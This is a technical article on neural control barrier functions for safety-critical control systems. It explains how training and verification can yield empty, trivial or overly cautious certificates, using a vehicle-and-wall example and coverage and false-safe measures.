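# Degenerate, vacuous and over-conservative solutions in learned safety certificates

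## What a safety certificate is and how one is learned

A safety certificate is a function on the states of a controlled system, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. If the function satisfies certain conditions, it proves that the system can stay out of unsafe states. For a long time, engineers built these functions by hand or with polynomial optimization. Since about 2018, many have instead trained neural networks, which can represent certificates for systems that the older methods could not handle. But training can produce a certificate that is mathematically correct and still useless, because it certifies no states, only a small part of the safe region, or only a system that has stopped moving.

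### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle moves along a straight track that ends at a wall. Its position p is its distance from the wall and must stay at or above 0. Its velocity v is negative while it approaches the wall. A controller sets the acceleration u, within the limit |u| ≤ 1. Control theorists call this system a double integrator. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) uses it to show how hard it is to get even a simple certificate right.

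The constraint set contains the states that break no safety rule now, which here means every state with p ≥ 0. In some of these states, a later violation is already unavoidable. At p = 0.5 and v = −2, the vehicle has not hit anything, but it needs 2 units of track to stop and has only half a unit. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a system that satisfies its constraints at one instant may be in a state from which no input can prevent a later violation.

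The maximal safe set, also called the viability kernel, is the set of all states from which the vehicle can avoid the wall forever. If v ≥ 0, the controller can choose u = 0 and p never falls. If v < 0, the best choice is u = 1, which brings the velocity to zero in time |v| over a distance of v²/2. With weaker braking, the vehicle travels farther before it stops. The maximal safe set therefore consists of the states with p ≥ 0 and either v ≥ 0 or v²/2 ≤ p.

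The window with p from 0 to 2 and v from −2 to 2 has an area of 8 and lies wholly inside the constraint set. The maximal safe set covers all 4 units of the half with v ≥ 0. In the other half, it covers the integral of 2 − v²/2 from v = −2 to v = 0, which is 8/3. The total is about 6.67 units, and the remaining 1.33 are states that satisfy the constraint but from which a crash is unavoidable. The input limit causes all of that loss, since with unlimited brakes the vehicle could stop from any p > 0. Many works that propose certificates still leave out actuator limits, as So and colleagues note.

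A set is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. To prove safety, one looks for such a set inside the constraint set, because every trajectory that starts there stays safe forever. The maximal safe set is the largest subset of the constraint set that can be made forward invariant with allowed inputs.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function (CBF) describes such a set through a single number h(x) for each state x. The certified set consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0. For a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, a valid CBF has to satisfy two conditions. First, h must be negative at every state outside the constraint set. Second, at every certified state some allowed input u must give

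dh/dt = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, usually α(h) = γh with γ > 0. On the edge of the certified set, where h = 0, the condition means h cannot decrease, so the system cannot leave the set. Further inside, h may decrease, but only at a limited rate. With α(h) = γh, h decays at most exponentially, so it never becomes negative.

Earlier versions of the theory required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions* that this is safe but needlessly strict, because it traps the system inside every level set of h, not just the outermost one. They also show that if some controller keeps a compact set {h ≥ 0} forward invariant, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, then h satisfies the relaxed CBF condition on that set for a suitable α. The relaxed condition therefore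 excludes no such set.

For the wall, a good h is the closest the vehicle will come to the wall if it brakes fully from now on:

h = p − v²/2 when v < 0, and h = p when v ≥ 0.

While the vehicle approaches the wall, dh/dt is −|v|(1 − u). Full braking makes this zero, which satisfies the condition at every certified state, and the certified set is the maximal safe set. Ames and colleagues describe the general construction, in which the designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre and defines h at each state as the smallest safety margin along the path the manoeuvre produces from that state. For most real systems, nobody can write this h in closed form.

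Solving the condition for u shows the effect of α. The vehicle must choose u ≥ 1 − γh/|v|. Suppose v = −1 and γ = 1. At p = 2 the bound is −0.5, so the vehicle may still accelerate gently toward the wall. At p = 1 the bound is 0.5, and at p = 0.5 the bound is 1, so it must brake fully. A larger γ lets the vehicle brake later. With γ = 0, which is the older condition, the vehicle must brake fully whenever it moves toward the wall, at any distance. Changing γ changes which controls are allowed inside the certified set, but not the set itself.

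Simple guesses for h work poorly when inputs are limited. One example from So and colleagues is the straight-line candidate h = v + kp, applied to states with p ≥ 0. For k = 1, it certifies the state p = 3, v = −3, from which the vehicle needs 4.5 units to stop but has only 3. With a smaller positive k, the line still crosses into states where the vehicle can't stop in time, but farther out, at p = 2/k². The only valid choice is k = 0, which forbids all motion toward the wall.

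### The safety filter

With a CBF in hand, a safety filter can supervise any other controller. The nominal controller, which pursues the task and may know nothing about safety, proposes an input u_nom. The filter then solves

minimize ½‖u − u_nom‖² over allowed inputs u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

If the proposed input satisfies the barrier condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest allowed input that satisfies the condition. For example, at p = 2, v = −1 and γ = 1, if the nominal controller outputs u = −1, the filter changes it to −0.5. The objective is quadratic and the barrier condition is linear in u, so when the input limits are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based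 Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

All of this requires h to be valid. If h certifies a state from which the brakes are too weak, the program has no solution at that state or a later one, and the filter has no safe action to return.

### Training a neural CBF

A neural CBF replaces the hand-made formula with a neural network. The basic recipe turns each condition into a penalty and evaluates the penalties at sampled states. So and colleagues write it with the opposite sign, so that negative values mean safe. With h ≥ 0 as the safe side, the loss is

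L = Σ max(0, h(x) + ε) over sampled unsafe states + Σ max(0, −dh/dt − c·h(x)) over all sampled states.

The first sum is positive when the network certifies an unsafe state as safe or comes within a small margin ε of doing so. The second is positive when h falls faster than the barrier condition allows. Here c corresponds to γ, and dh/dt is calculated from the dynamics under the chosen controller. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to bring L toward zero.

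In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field's first years, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) give the example of a satellite that must stay between 0.25 and 1.5 units from a target. They sampled 100,000 states, each with three positions and three velocities, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. For the derivative condition, they solved the filter's quadratic program at every sample, with a slack variable that allows the constraint to be violated, and penalized the slack. They also penalized h < 0 at states labelled safe, a term that the basic loss lacks. In simulation, the resulting filter kept the satellite within bounds.

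Even a loss of zero would not prove the certificate valid, because the conditions must hold at every state and the loss is computed at only finitely many. In six dimensions, 100,000 points are sparse, since a regular grid of that size has fewer than seven points along each axis. The states that matter most lie on the edge of the certified set, where h = 0. That edge has no volume, so random samples practically never land on it. A violation in a narrow gap between samples is enough to let a trajectory leave the set. Dawson and colleagues therefore treat zero loss on samples only as statistical evidence of validity.

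Closing the gap takes a verifier, a program that checks whole regions. An early method checked a grid of points and required each to pass by a margin large enough to cover the largest possible change before the next point. Others used exact solvers, which scaled poorly; one that Dawson and colleagues cite had been demonstrated on networks of just 16 neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), describes how newer verifiers use bounds. For each box of states, the verifier computes a linear function that provably lies below the quantity that has to be positive. If the function's minimum over the box is positive, the whole box passes. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and checks the pieces, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor.

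Barrier conditions in continuous time are harder to verify than most because they involve the network's gradient as well as its output. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extended linear bounds to gradients in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* and could verify larger networks than exact solvers could. They still describe verification as what limits network size.

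Zero loss at sampled states does not guarantee that a certificate is valid, but two recent papers propose losses that provide this guarantee. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the loss over sets of states instead of points, so a certificate is valid by construction once training converges. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a loss for monotone networks that certifies safety when it reaches zero.

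Even a proof covers only the model of the system used in it. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the barrier condition while the system runs. The monitor accumulates evidence that the certificate's value is drifting the wrong way on average, and raises an alarm once the evidence passes a threshold chosen to cap the false-alarm rate.

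### What the conditions leave open

Better verification does not solve the other problem, which is how much the certificate covers. Vertovec and colleagues write validity as one logical formula. It requires h to be negative at every state outside the constraint set, and at every state inside the set it requires either that h is negative or that the barrier condition holds. A function h that equals −1 everywhere satisfies this formula, so even a perfect verifier would accept it as a valid CBF, although it certifies no state as safe.

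The conditions restrict which states a certificate may include but set no minimum on how many. At every certified state, some input must keep h from falling too fast, while uncertified states carry no such requirement. A small nonempty set is valid only if the system can remain in it, but the empty set is always valid. A suitably shaped patch around a parked vehicle is also valid, and the conditions do not rank it below the full 6.67 units. The basic sampled loss does not favor larger sets either. Its minimizer may have a small or even empty certified set, as So and colleagues point out, even though the loss applies the derivative penalty to uncertified samples too.

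A designer who wants coverage has to require it separately. Vertovec and colleagues mention specifying a set of initial states that the certified set must contain, or searching for the certificate with the largest volume. The first is hard because it requires knowing in advance which states are safe, and the second because it adds a training objective that can conflict with validity.

A solution is *degenerate* if it minimizes the training objective but carries no useful information about the system's safety. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) reports an example on an inverted pendulum, where a network trained only to satisfy a Hamilton–Jacobi equation for the safety value learned to output the same constant at every state.

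A certificate is *vacuous* if it is valid only because its certified set is empty, like h = −1 at the wall, or if its guarantee rules out nothing. The second kind occurs in systems with random disturbances, where a certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. A constant function can satisfy all the conditions that Cao and colleagues list and guarantee only that this probability is at least zero. A degenerate solution is often also vacuous, but "degenerate" describes what the training objective rewarded, while "vacuous" describes what the finished certificate proves.

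An *over-conservative* certificate is valid and not empty, but it certifies or permits much less than is safe. The rule that forbids all motion toward the wall certifies only 4 of the 6.67 safe units. The filter alone can also cause over-conservatism. With γ = 0, the vehicle brakes as hard as it can from a hundred units away, even if the certificate covers every safe state.

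## How an empty certified set can reach zero training loss

The definition of a CBF allows an empty certified set, as the constant function h = −1 showed, but a training loss can be stricter. Whether an empty set can reach zero loss depends on where the loss checks the barrier condition and whether it requires the certified set to include particular states.

### Where the loss checks the barrier condition

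Many definitions require the barrier condition only on the certified set. For example, *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines h as a barrier function if some α makes the condition hold at every state with h ≥ 0. A loss that follows this definition adds a derivative penalty only at samples with h ≥ 0. If h is negative everywhere, no sample incurs this penalty. The penalty on unsafe states, max(0, h + ε), is also zero as long as h stays at or below −ε. Every such function therefore has zero loss, and a network can reach one just by lowering its last layer's bias. The gradient is also zero there, so further training doesn't change the network.

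Other methods check only the edge of the set, where h = 0, because a trajectory must cross it to leave. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) takes its edge samples from a narrow belt of states where h is close to zero. If h is too low everywhere for any state to fall in the belt, the derivative penalty again has no states to apply to.

The basic loss for a neural CBF checks the condition at all sampled states, certified or not, which makes the condition much harder to satisfy with an empty certified set. With α(h) = γh, h must rise at a rate of at least γ|h| wherever it is negative. The constant function h = −1 has dh/dt = 0, so it falls short of the required rate by γ at every sample.

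The all-states condition is stricter than safety requires, and it penalizes some perfect certificates, such as the braking formula for the vehicle and the wall, h = p − v²/2. At p = 0.5 and v = −2, h is −1.5 and full braking only keeps it constant, but the condition requires it to rise at a rate of at least 1.5γ.

A third formulation requires h to be at least 0 on a set of initial states chosen by the designer. The function h = −1 then incurs a penalty of 1 at every sampled initial state, regardless of where the loss checks the derivative. A certificate that meets this requirement cannot have an empty certified set, although the set may be no larger than required.

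### The shifted Lyapunov function

So and colleagues argue that an empty set can reach zero loss even when the loss checks all samples. Their example starts from a control Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Some allowed input always makes V fall. They assume that it falls exponentially, with dV/dt ≤ −ĉV, where the rate ĉ is greater than the rate c in the loss.

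Now let h = −V − d for a small d > 0. V is never negative, so h is at most −d everywhere and the certified set is empty. But h still rises along trajectories because V falls, and the loss rewards this at uncertified states. According to So and colleagues, the loss is zero for small enough d.

The loss requires dh/dt to be at least c(V + d). Since dh/dt is at least ĉV, the penalty is zero wherever (ĉ − c)V ≥ cd, which holds everywhere except in a small region around the equilibrium. The condition must fail at the equilibrium because h is at its maximum there and cannot rise, but the loss requires dh/dt to be at least cd.

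So the shifted function violates the exact all-states condition. But the loss is a sum over finitely many samples. If none of them is exactly the equilibrium, a small enough d leaves no sample in the failing region, and the loss is exactly zero. The argument therefore holds for the sampled loss but not for the condition that the loss approximates.

### A numerical check

One example is the system dx/dt = −x on the interval from −1 to 1, with unsafe states |x| ≥ 0.9 and α(h) = h. It has no input, and x decays to zero, so every state with |x| < 0.9 is safe. With V = x² and d = 0.01, the shifted function is h = −x² − 0.01.

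Along trajectories dh/dt = 2x², and the condition requires at least x² + 0.01. This holds when |x| ≥ 0.1. Closer to zero, the derivative falls short by 0.01 − x², which is at most 0.01. The average shortfall over the whole interval is

½ ∫ (0.01 − x²) dx from −0.1 to 0.1 ≈ 0.0007.

The penalty on unsafe states is zero for any ε up to 0.82.

The function h = 0.8 − x² also has derivative 2x², but the condition now only requires the derivative to be at least x² − 0.8, which always holds. At |x| = 0.9 the function equals −0.01, so the total loss is zero when ε is no larger than 0.01. This function certifies every state with |x| ≤ 0.894, which is more than 99% of the safe states.

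The losses of the nearly perfect certificate and the empty one thus differ by 0.0007, and even that difference depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying the empty function by 0.1 lowers its loss to 0.00007 without changing what it certifies. A training run that stops once the loss is below 0.001 could end with either certificate.

Whether the empty function reaches exactly zero loss depends on the samples. The band where it fails the condition takes up a tenth of the interval. Twenty uniform random samples all miss it with a probability of 12%, and a hundred almost never do. Misses can be much more likely in higher dimensions. If the state has six coordinates, all decaying in the same way, and h = −|x|² − 0.01, the condition fails inside a ball of radius 0.1, which fills about 0.000008% of the cube from −1 to 1. If training uses 100,000 random samples, as in the satellite example, all of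 them miss the ball with a probability of about 99%. Drawing fresh samples at every step would help slowly, since only about one sample in 12 million lands in the ball.

### What the exact condition rules out

If the all-states condition holds exactly, the certified set cannot be empty, provided that h is continuous on a closed, bounded domain that trajectories never leave. Suppose the set were empty. Then h would be negative throughout the domain and have a largest value −m, with m > 0. The condition would make h rise at a rate of at least γm at every state, so h would eventually exceed −m along any trajectory, which is impossible. For a general α, the same argument works with the rate −α(−m), which is also positive.

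The argument does not rule out a set that is almost empty. The function h = −x² satisfies the condition exactly and certifies only the point x = 0. In the family h = a − x², the average loss is positive when a is negative and zero for every a from 0 to 0.81 − ε. Training that starts with an empty set can therefore stop as soon as the set contains one point.

The all-states condition guarantees a nonempty certified set only if trajectories also stay in the domain. For example, a vehicle drives away from a wall at a constant speed of 1, and the training samples cover distances p from 0 to 2. Every state with p ≥ 0 is safe, but the function h = −e^(−2p) certifies none of them. Its derivative along the trajectory is 2e^(−2p), twice what the condition requires with γ = 1, so h satisfies the condition throughout the sampled range. It can keep rising toward zero because the vehicle leaves the range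 before h has to stop rising. Training often uses a box of states that some trajectories leave, so the all-states condition alone does not rule out an empty set there.

Training on finite samples also weakens the protection. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) warned that minimal loss on the samples may not mean zero loss over the whole domain.

Training on fixed samples can also produce a network that violates the condition only between them. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, trained a network to fit an increasing function and penalized negative slopes at 200 fixed points. With a network built from sine waves, the penalty vanished while the slope stayed negative between some of the points. For an h that is negative everywhere, only one small violation, around its peak, has to fall between the samples.

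### A condition that covers all states in name only

A method can also check every state and still accept an empty set. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) works in discrete time with sampled transitions from a state x to its successor x⁺. It divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with the samples as corners, and makes h linear on each piece. Such a function is equivalent to a neural network with ReLU units. An added error term covers the states between the corners, so the guarantee holds everywhere.

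Without the error term, the condition is h(x⁺) ≥ γᵢh(x), where the optimizer chooses a separate multiplier γᵢ ≥ 0 for each piece. If a state is certified, the condition keeps its successor certified. If a state is uncertified, a large γᵢ allows almost any successor. With h = −1 everywhere, any multiplier above 1 satisfies the condition, even with the error term. This freedom is deliberate, since safety doesn't require anything of uncertified states, but it removes the protection that a fixed γ would give.

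Strong and colleagues prove that if their algorithm finds a valid starting function, it always returns a valid safe set, but they note that this set can be empty. A second stage raises h wherever it is negative at the corners, but the procedure guarantees only a local optimum. In their two-dimensional tests, the sets were far from empty. On a linear system with inputs, the certified set's volume was close to that of the maximal safe set.

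### How counterexamples can shrink the set

Many methods now combine training with a verifier. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a typical loop. Training runs until the loss is zero, and a verifier then searches for counterexamples, which are states that break one of the conditions. If it finds one, training resumes with extra samples from near that state. The loop ends when the verifier finds no counterexamples.

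Suppose the counterexample is a certified state from which the system leaves the certified set. Training can fix this by changing the controller or the certificate so that the condition holds there. It can also lower h until the state is no longer certified. If the loss counts violations only at certified states, either change removes the penalty for that state.

The choice is explicit in the loss of Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. They certify a region of attraction, the set of states from which a system provably converges to an equilibrium, instead of a safe set. If h ≥ 0 marks that region, the penalty at a state x is the positive part of

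min(h(x), r(x)),

where r(x) measures how badly the stability condition fails at x, including how far the next state lands outside the domain. The gradient of a minimum comes only from the smaller term. At a state just inside the region, with h = 0.02 and r = 0.3, gradient descent lowers h and does nothing directly about r. Deep inside the region, where h is large and r is small, it repairs the violation instead. The region therefore tends to lose difficult states at its edge, and each loss exposes new states to the same treatment.

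Shi and colleagues say that a "vacuously small" region would satisfy their condition trivially, so they consider it necessary to add a term that penalizes the network when too few random states fall inside the region. On their largest test, a drone model with eight state variables, the certified region has a volume of 0.0000011, roughly a tenth of a percent of a box with volume about 0.001. An earlier counterexample-based method had certified a region 164 times smaller. This comparison is weak evidence about shrinkage because the earlier method also had a term for region size, the two methods differ in other ways, and nobody knows how much of the box a perfect certificate could cover.

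*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison. The controller is fixed, so training can only exclude a failing state or certify its successor as well. The method counts violations only at certified states and requires no initial set, so an h that is negative everywhere would pass the verifier. Training begins by deliberately shrinking the certified set to make verification easier.

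They then compared two ways of finding counterexamples. One follows gradients to isolated bad states. The other maps out whole regions where the conditions fail and samples from them. On a robot arm with six state variables, certificates trained on isolated states covered 49% of the states from which the fixed controller stayed safe in simulation, while those trained on samples from whole regions covered 70%. Both methods covered about 45% on a cart that balances a pole and 97% on a simple pendulum.

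All of these certificates passed formal verification, so validity did not determine how much they covered. The robot arm result also shows that a more thorough search for violations need not produce a smaller set. Clement and colleagues attribute the gain to better information about the shape of the failing region, which saves the network from correcting isolated states one at a time. The final percentages do not show how much of the missing area was pushed out during training and how much was lost in the initial shrinking and never recovered.

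### Required initial sets and positive margins

The method in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* cannot reach zero loss with an empty certified set, because every initial state must remain certified. This holds even though the method includes a term that pushes selected states out of the set when training fails to reach zero loss, and a derivative penalty that switches off for regions wholly outside the set.

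The requirement that h be at least 0 on the initial states matters even more in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, which checks the derivative only at the edge of the certified set. Without an initial set, h = −1 would pass because its certified set is empty and has no edge. With the requirement, a continuous h that is negative on the unsafe states must cross zero somewhere between them and the initial states, so there is an edge where the derivative can be checked.

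Positive margins exclude another trivial solution, the constant h = 0. If all the inequalities allowed equality, h = 0 would satisfy them all, because it is neither negative on the initial set nor positive on the unsafe set, and its derivative is zero. In a barrier-function test, Wiedemann and colleagues therefore require h ≥ 0.001 on the initial set and h ≤ −0.001 on the unsafe set. The margin on the initial set also gives the certified set a nonempty interior, because a continuous function that is at least 0.001 at a point stays positive nearby. The monotonicity method requires a similar gap between the values on initial and unsafe states.

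A margin on the derivative makes an empty set easier to detect. In the one-dimensional example, if dh/dt must exceed the required value by 0.05, h = −x² − 0.01 fails for |x| below 0.245 instead of 0.1, and reducing d cannot bring that limit below 0.22. The useful function h = 0.8 − x² still passes everywhere. However, a network can weaken this effect by multiplying h by a large number, because the effect depends on the scale of h.

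None of these devices lowers the loss for a certificate that covers more than the minimum, which is the initial states and every state the system reaches from them. If the initial set is |x| ≤ 0.1, the function h = 0.01 − x² has zero loss and certifies only 11% of the safe states. In the test by Wiedemann and colleagues, a small network met all the conditions after about 2,000 gradient steps. Its loss was then zero and its weights stopped changing, so the certified set stayed at whatever size it had reached. A larger initial set raises the minimum, but if it includes a state that no controller can keep safe, no valid certificate exists.

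How much this matters depends on the purpose of the certificate. The monotonicity method proves that a freeway model with 1,000 road segments never exceeds a level of 40 on any segment if all segments start between 0 and 5. If traffic always starts in that range, this proof is enough, even if the certificate covers little else. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, narrow the guarantee further. They check the derivative only along sampled trajectories from the initial set, and derive a probabilistic guarantee that applies over a fixed period to new trajectories starting in that set, but not to those starting from other states with h ≥ 0.

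A safety filter needs a certified set that extends well beyond the initial states, because it checks whatever state the nominal controller is heading for and blocks any move out of the set. If the set contains little else, the filter will stop the system from going almost anywhere outside the initial states, including to safe states.

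## Measuring how much a certificate and its filter allow

A filter can block safe motion because its certified set is small. Even with a large set, it can block safe motion if α makes it intervene too early, like the filter that brakes a vehicle a hundred units from the wall. Neither fault matters much if the task never leads to the blocked states. Researchers therefore measure the certified set, the filter's changes to proposed actions, and the completed task separately.

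### Measures of the certified set

Measures of a set compare volumes inside a bounded box X of states. If C is the part of the certified set inside the box and S is the part of the maximal safe set inside it, then

volume fraction = vol(C) / vol(X),

coverage = vol(C ∩ S) / vol(S).

The volume fraction requires only h, but coverage also requires S, which engineers usually compute on a grid of states. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so Derajić and colleagues could obtain S for only seven of their 15 test systems, all of which had four or fewer variables.

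For larger systems, they rely on simulation. Starting from each sampled state, they run the system under a test controller for a fixed time and record whether it stays in the constraint set. The simulations give three more measures:

false-safe rate = share of certified states from which the system leaves the constraint set,

false-unsafe rate = share of uncertified states from which the system stays safe,

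effective safe volume = volume fraction × (1 − false-safe rate).

The effective safe volume is the share of the box that is both certified and safe in simulation.

In the example of the vehicle and the wall, the window with p from 0 to 2 and v from −2 to 2 has an area of 8, and S covers 6.67 of it. If the test controller brakes fully while the vehicle approaches the wall and otherwise holds its speed, the vehicle stays safe whenever it starts in S.

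Take h = p − v²/4 when v < 0 and h = p when v ≥ 0, which would be correct if the brakes were twice as strong. This function certifies all 4 units with v ≥ 0. For v < 0, the certified area is the integral of 2 − v²/4 from v = −2 to v = 0, which is 3.33. The total is 7.33, a volume fraction of 92%. The certified set contains all of S, so coverage is 100%. The vehicle crashes from the remaining 0.67 certified units, so the false-safe rate is 0.67/7.33, or 9%. It also crashes from every uncertified state, so the false-unsafe rate is 0%. The effective safe volume is 0.92 × 0.91, or 0.83.

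The same calculation for five other candidates gives:

| Certificate | Volume fraction | Coverage | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Effective safe volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, h = −1 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 83% | 0 |
| Only states with v ≥ 0 | 50% | 60% | 0% | 67% | 0.50 |
| Straight line, h = p + v | 75% | 90% | 0% | 33% | 0.75 |
| Correct braking formula | 83% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.83 |
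| Brakes assumed twice as strong | 92% | 100% | 9% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Whole constraint set | 100% | 100% | 17% | undefined | 0.83 |

The whole constraint set has the highest volume fraction, although the vehicle crashes from a sixth of it. Coverage and effective safe volume are the same in the last three rows, because adding unsafe states to a set that already contains S changes neither number. The rule that forbids all motion toward the wall has as good a false-safe rate as the correct formula, and the rate is undefined for an empty set because its denominator is zero.

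Intersection over union, vol(C ∩ S)/vol(C ∪ S), falls when the set is too small or too large, so it cannot show which error occurred. The straight line, which is cautious, scores 0.90, and the formula with overrated brakes, which certifies states that lead to a crash, scores 0.91.

The volume fraction also depends on the box, so fractions from different boxes are not comparable. For example, extending the box to p = 4 raises the correct formula's volume fraction from 83% to 92%, because the added area is all safe.

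### Validity and coverage in 2023

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, proposed two measures that check the certificate's conditions at sampled states instead of simulating long trajectories. They trained networks to predict how long a cart can keep a pole balanced, and certified the states whose predicted value exceeded a threshold. Their validity measure is the share of sampled states that are either uncertified, or safe and have an action that keeps at least 90% of h at the next step. Their coverage measure is the share of sampled states with h ≥ 0, which is the volume fraction defined above and not coverage of the maximal safe set.

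Tan and colleagues introduced the volume fraction because a certificate with an empty set, which they call trivial, has perfect validity. During training, one measure fell as the other rose. A plain network ended with a validity of 0.476 and a volume fraction of 0.767, while a network with a bounded output ended with 0.752 and 0.477.

Part of this trade-off comes from the definition of validity. An uncertified state always passes, so removing a state that violates a condition from the certified set raises validity even if nothing else improves. Dividing the share of states that fail by the share that are certified removes this effect. About 68% of certified states failed in the plain network (0.524/0.767), compared with 52% in the bounded one (0.248/0.477). These ratios are approximate because the published numbers are averages over five training runs, but the improvement appears much smaller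 than the rise in validity from 0.476 to 0.752.

Total reward, the usual score in reinforcement learning, did not reveal the problem. The controllers from the plain and bounded networks earned 493 and 500 of a possible 500 points. When Tan and colleagues used the same networks to filter random actions, the pole stayed up for about 9 steps on average with the plain network and 21 with the bounded one.

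### How the test controller changes the result

A certificate can be invalid even if its false-safe rate is zero. The straight line h = p + v has a false-safe rate of zero in the window, but with γ = 1 it violates the barrier condition at about 4% of the states it certifies there. One of these states is p = 1.9, v = −1.8, where h = 0.1. Even under full braking, h falls at a rate of 0.8, while the condition allows at most 0.1. The vehicle leaves the certified set but still stops in time, because it needs 1.62 units to stop and has 1.9.

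Conversely, a filter can cause crashes from states that passed the test. Suppose a filter uses the formula with overrated brakes and γ = 10, and the nominal controller always accelerates toward the wall. The vehicle starts at rest at p = 2, which the test with full braking correctly counts as safe. The filter first intervenes at p = 0.82, when the speed is 1.54 and the vehicle needs 1.18 units to stop, so it crashes.

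Measuring a filter's safety requires simulating the filter itself, with nominal controllers that push the system toward danger. For example, So and colleagues simulated a filter on a model of an F-16 fighter jet, using a nominal controller that steered the aircraft nose-first into the ground.

The length of the simulation also matters, because a short one can miss slow failures. Derajić and colleagues ran simulations of three to five seconds, depending on the system. If time in the wall example is measured in seconds, a vehicle drifting toward the wall at a speed of 0.1 from p = 2 takes 20 seconds to hit it, so a five-second test would record no failure.

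The false-unsafe rate depends even more on the test controller. One of the systems tested by Derajić and colleagues is a model of the trunk of a four-legged robot standing on all its feet. It has nine state variables: height, roll, pitch, and six linear and angular velocities. The controller sets the force at each foot and has to keep the height between 0.18 and 0.42 meters and the roll and pitch within 0.4 radians. Derajić and colleagues trained certificates in three ways, with five runs each:

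| Training | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Effective safe volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi equation only | 99.98% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| Labels from a search over all controls | undefined, set empty in every run | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| VertexCBF, with labels from a search over extreme controls | 0.07% | 3.14% | 0.07 |

Judged by the false-unsafe rate alone, the two useless certificates are perfect and the useful one is the worst.

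The reason lies in the simulations. For each certificate, Derajić and colleagues used the controller that makes the learned h rise as fast as possible:

u(x) = argmax over allowed u of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u).

If h carries no useful information about safety, neither does this controller. The trunk then leaves the constraint set from nearly every starting state, so almost no uncertified state counts as safe. The 0.00% rate makes the certificate look good only because the controller cannot keep the trunk up.

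VertexCBF's controller kept the trunk safe when it started in about 10% of the box, namely the certified 7% and 3.14% of the remaining 93%. If this controller were the common test for all three certificates, the empty set would have a false-unsafe rate of about 10%, because it rejects all of these states.

An empty set can have a high rate on an easier system. Derajić and colleagues recorded 84% for an empty set on a point mass avoiding a ball in three dimensions, where the vehicle misses the ball from most states even with a poor controller.

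Averaging over training runs can also hide empty sets. A run that ends with an empty set has no false-safe rate, so it drops out of the average. If four runs end empty and a fifth certifies a tiny patch that is truly safe, the average false-safe rate is 0%. Derajić and colleagues count each empty run as zero in the average effective safe volume, so these failures lower that average.

### Small sets in many dimensions

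To estimate a volume fraction, one draws states uniformly from the box and computes the fraction with h ≥ 0. With N samples and a true fraction q, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/N). For q = 0.07 and a million samples, this is about 0.00026, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

Small sets in many dimensions are much harder to find. A box-shaped set that spans a fifth of each of nine axes fills only 0.2⁹, or about 0.00005%, of the full box. There is about a 60% chance that a million uniform samples all miss it, which gives an estimate of zero, the same as for an empty set.

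A few samples in the certified set give only a loose bound on the false-safe rate. If 20 samples land in the set and none leads to a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

Derajić and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing starting states so that about half are certified and half are not. They draw states uniformly, evaluate h, and discard those they don't need before running any simulations. They estimate the volume fraction from the original draws, since the balanced sample would always give about one half. Evaluating h takes much less computation than simulating a trajectory, but enough draws must still land in the certified set. For the nine-dimensional example, collecting half a million certified states would take about a trillion draws.

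### Measures of the filter

The natural standard for a filter is to intervene only when it must. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines such a filter for discrete-time systems. At a state in the maximal safe set, an action is safe if every possible next state is also in that set. A perfect safety filter, also called least-restrictive, always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. It can replace an unsafe action with any safe one. Oh and colleagues use this definition to prove that filtering need not reduce the long-run performance of a learned controller.

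Even with full coverage, a CBF filter can be far from perfect. Suppose the vehicle moves toward the wall at a speed of 1, the nominal controller proposes u = −1, and the filter acts every 0.1 time units. After one step, the vehicle has moved 0.105 units and its speed is 1.1, which gives a stopping distance of 0.605. The action is therefore safe if p is at least 0.71 at the start of the step, and a perfect filter allows it down to that distance. The CBF filter with the correct braking formula starts to correct the action at p = 2.5 with γ = 1, and at p = 0.9 with γ = 5.

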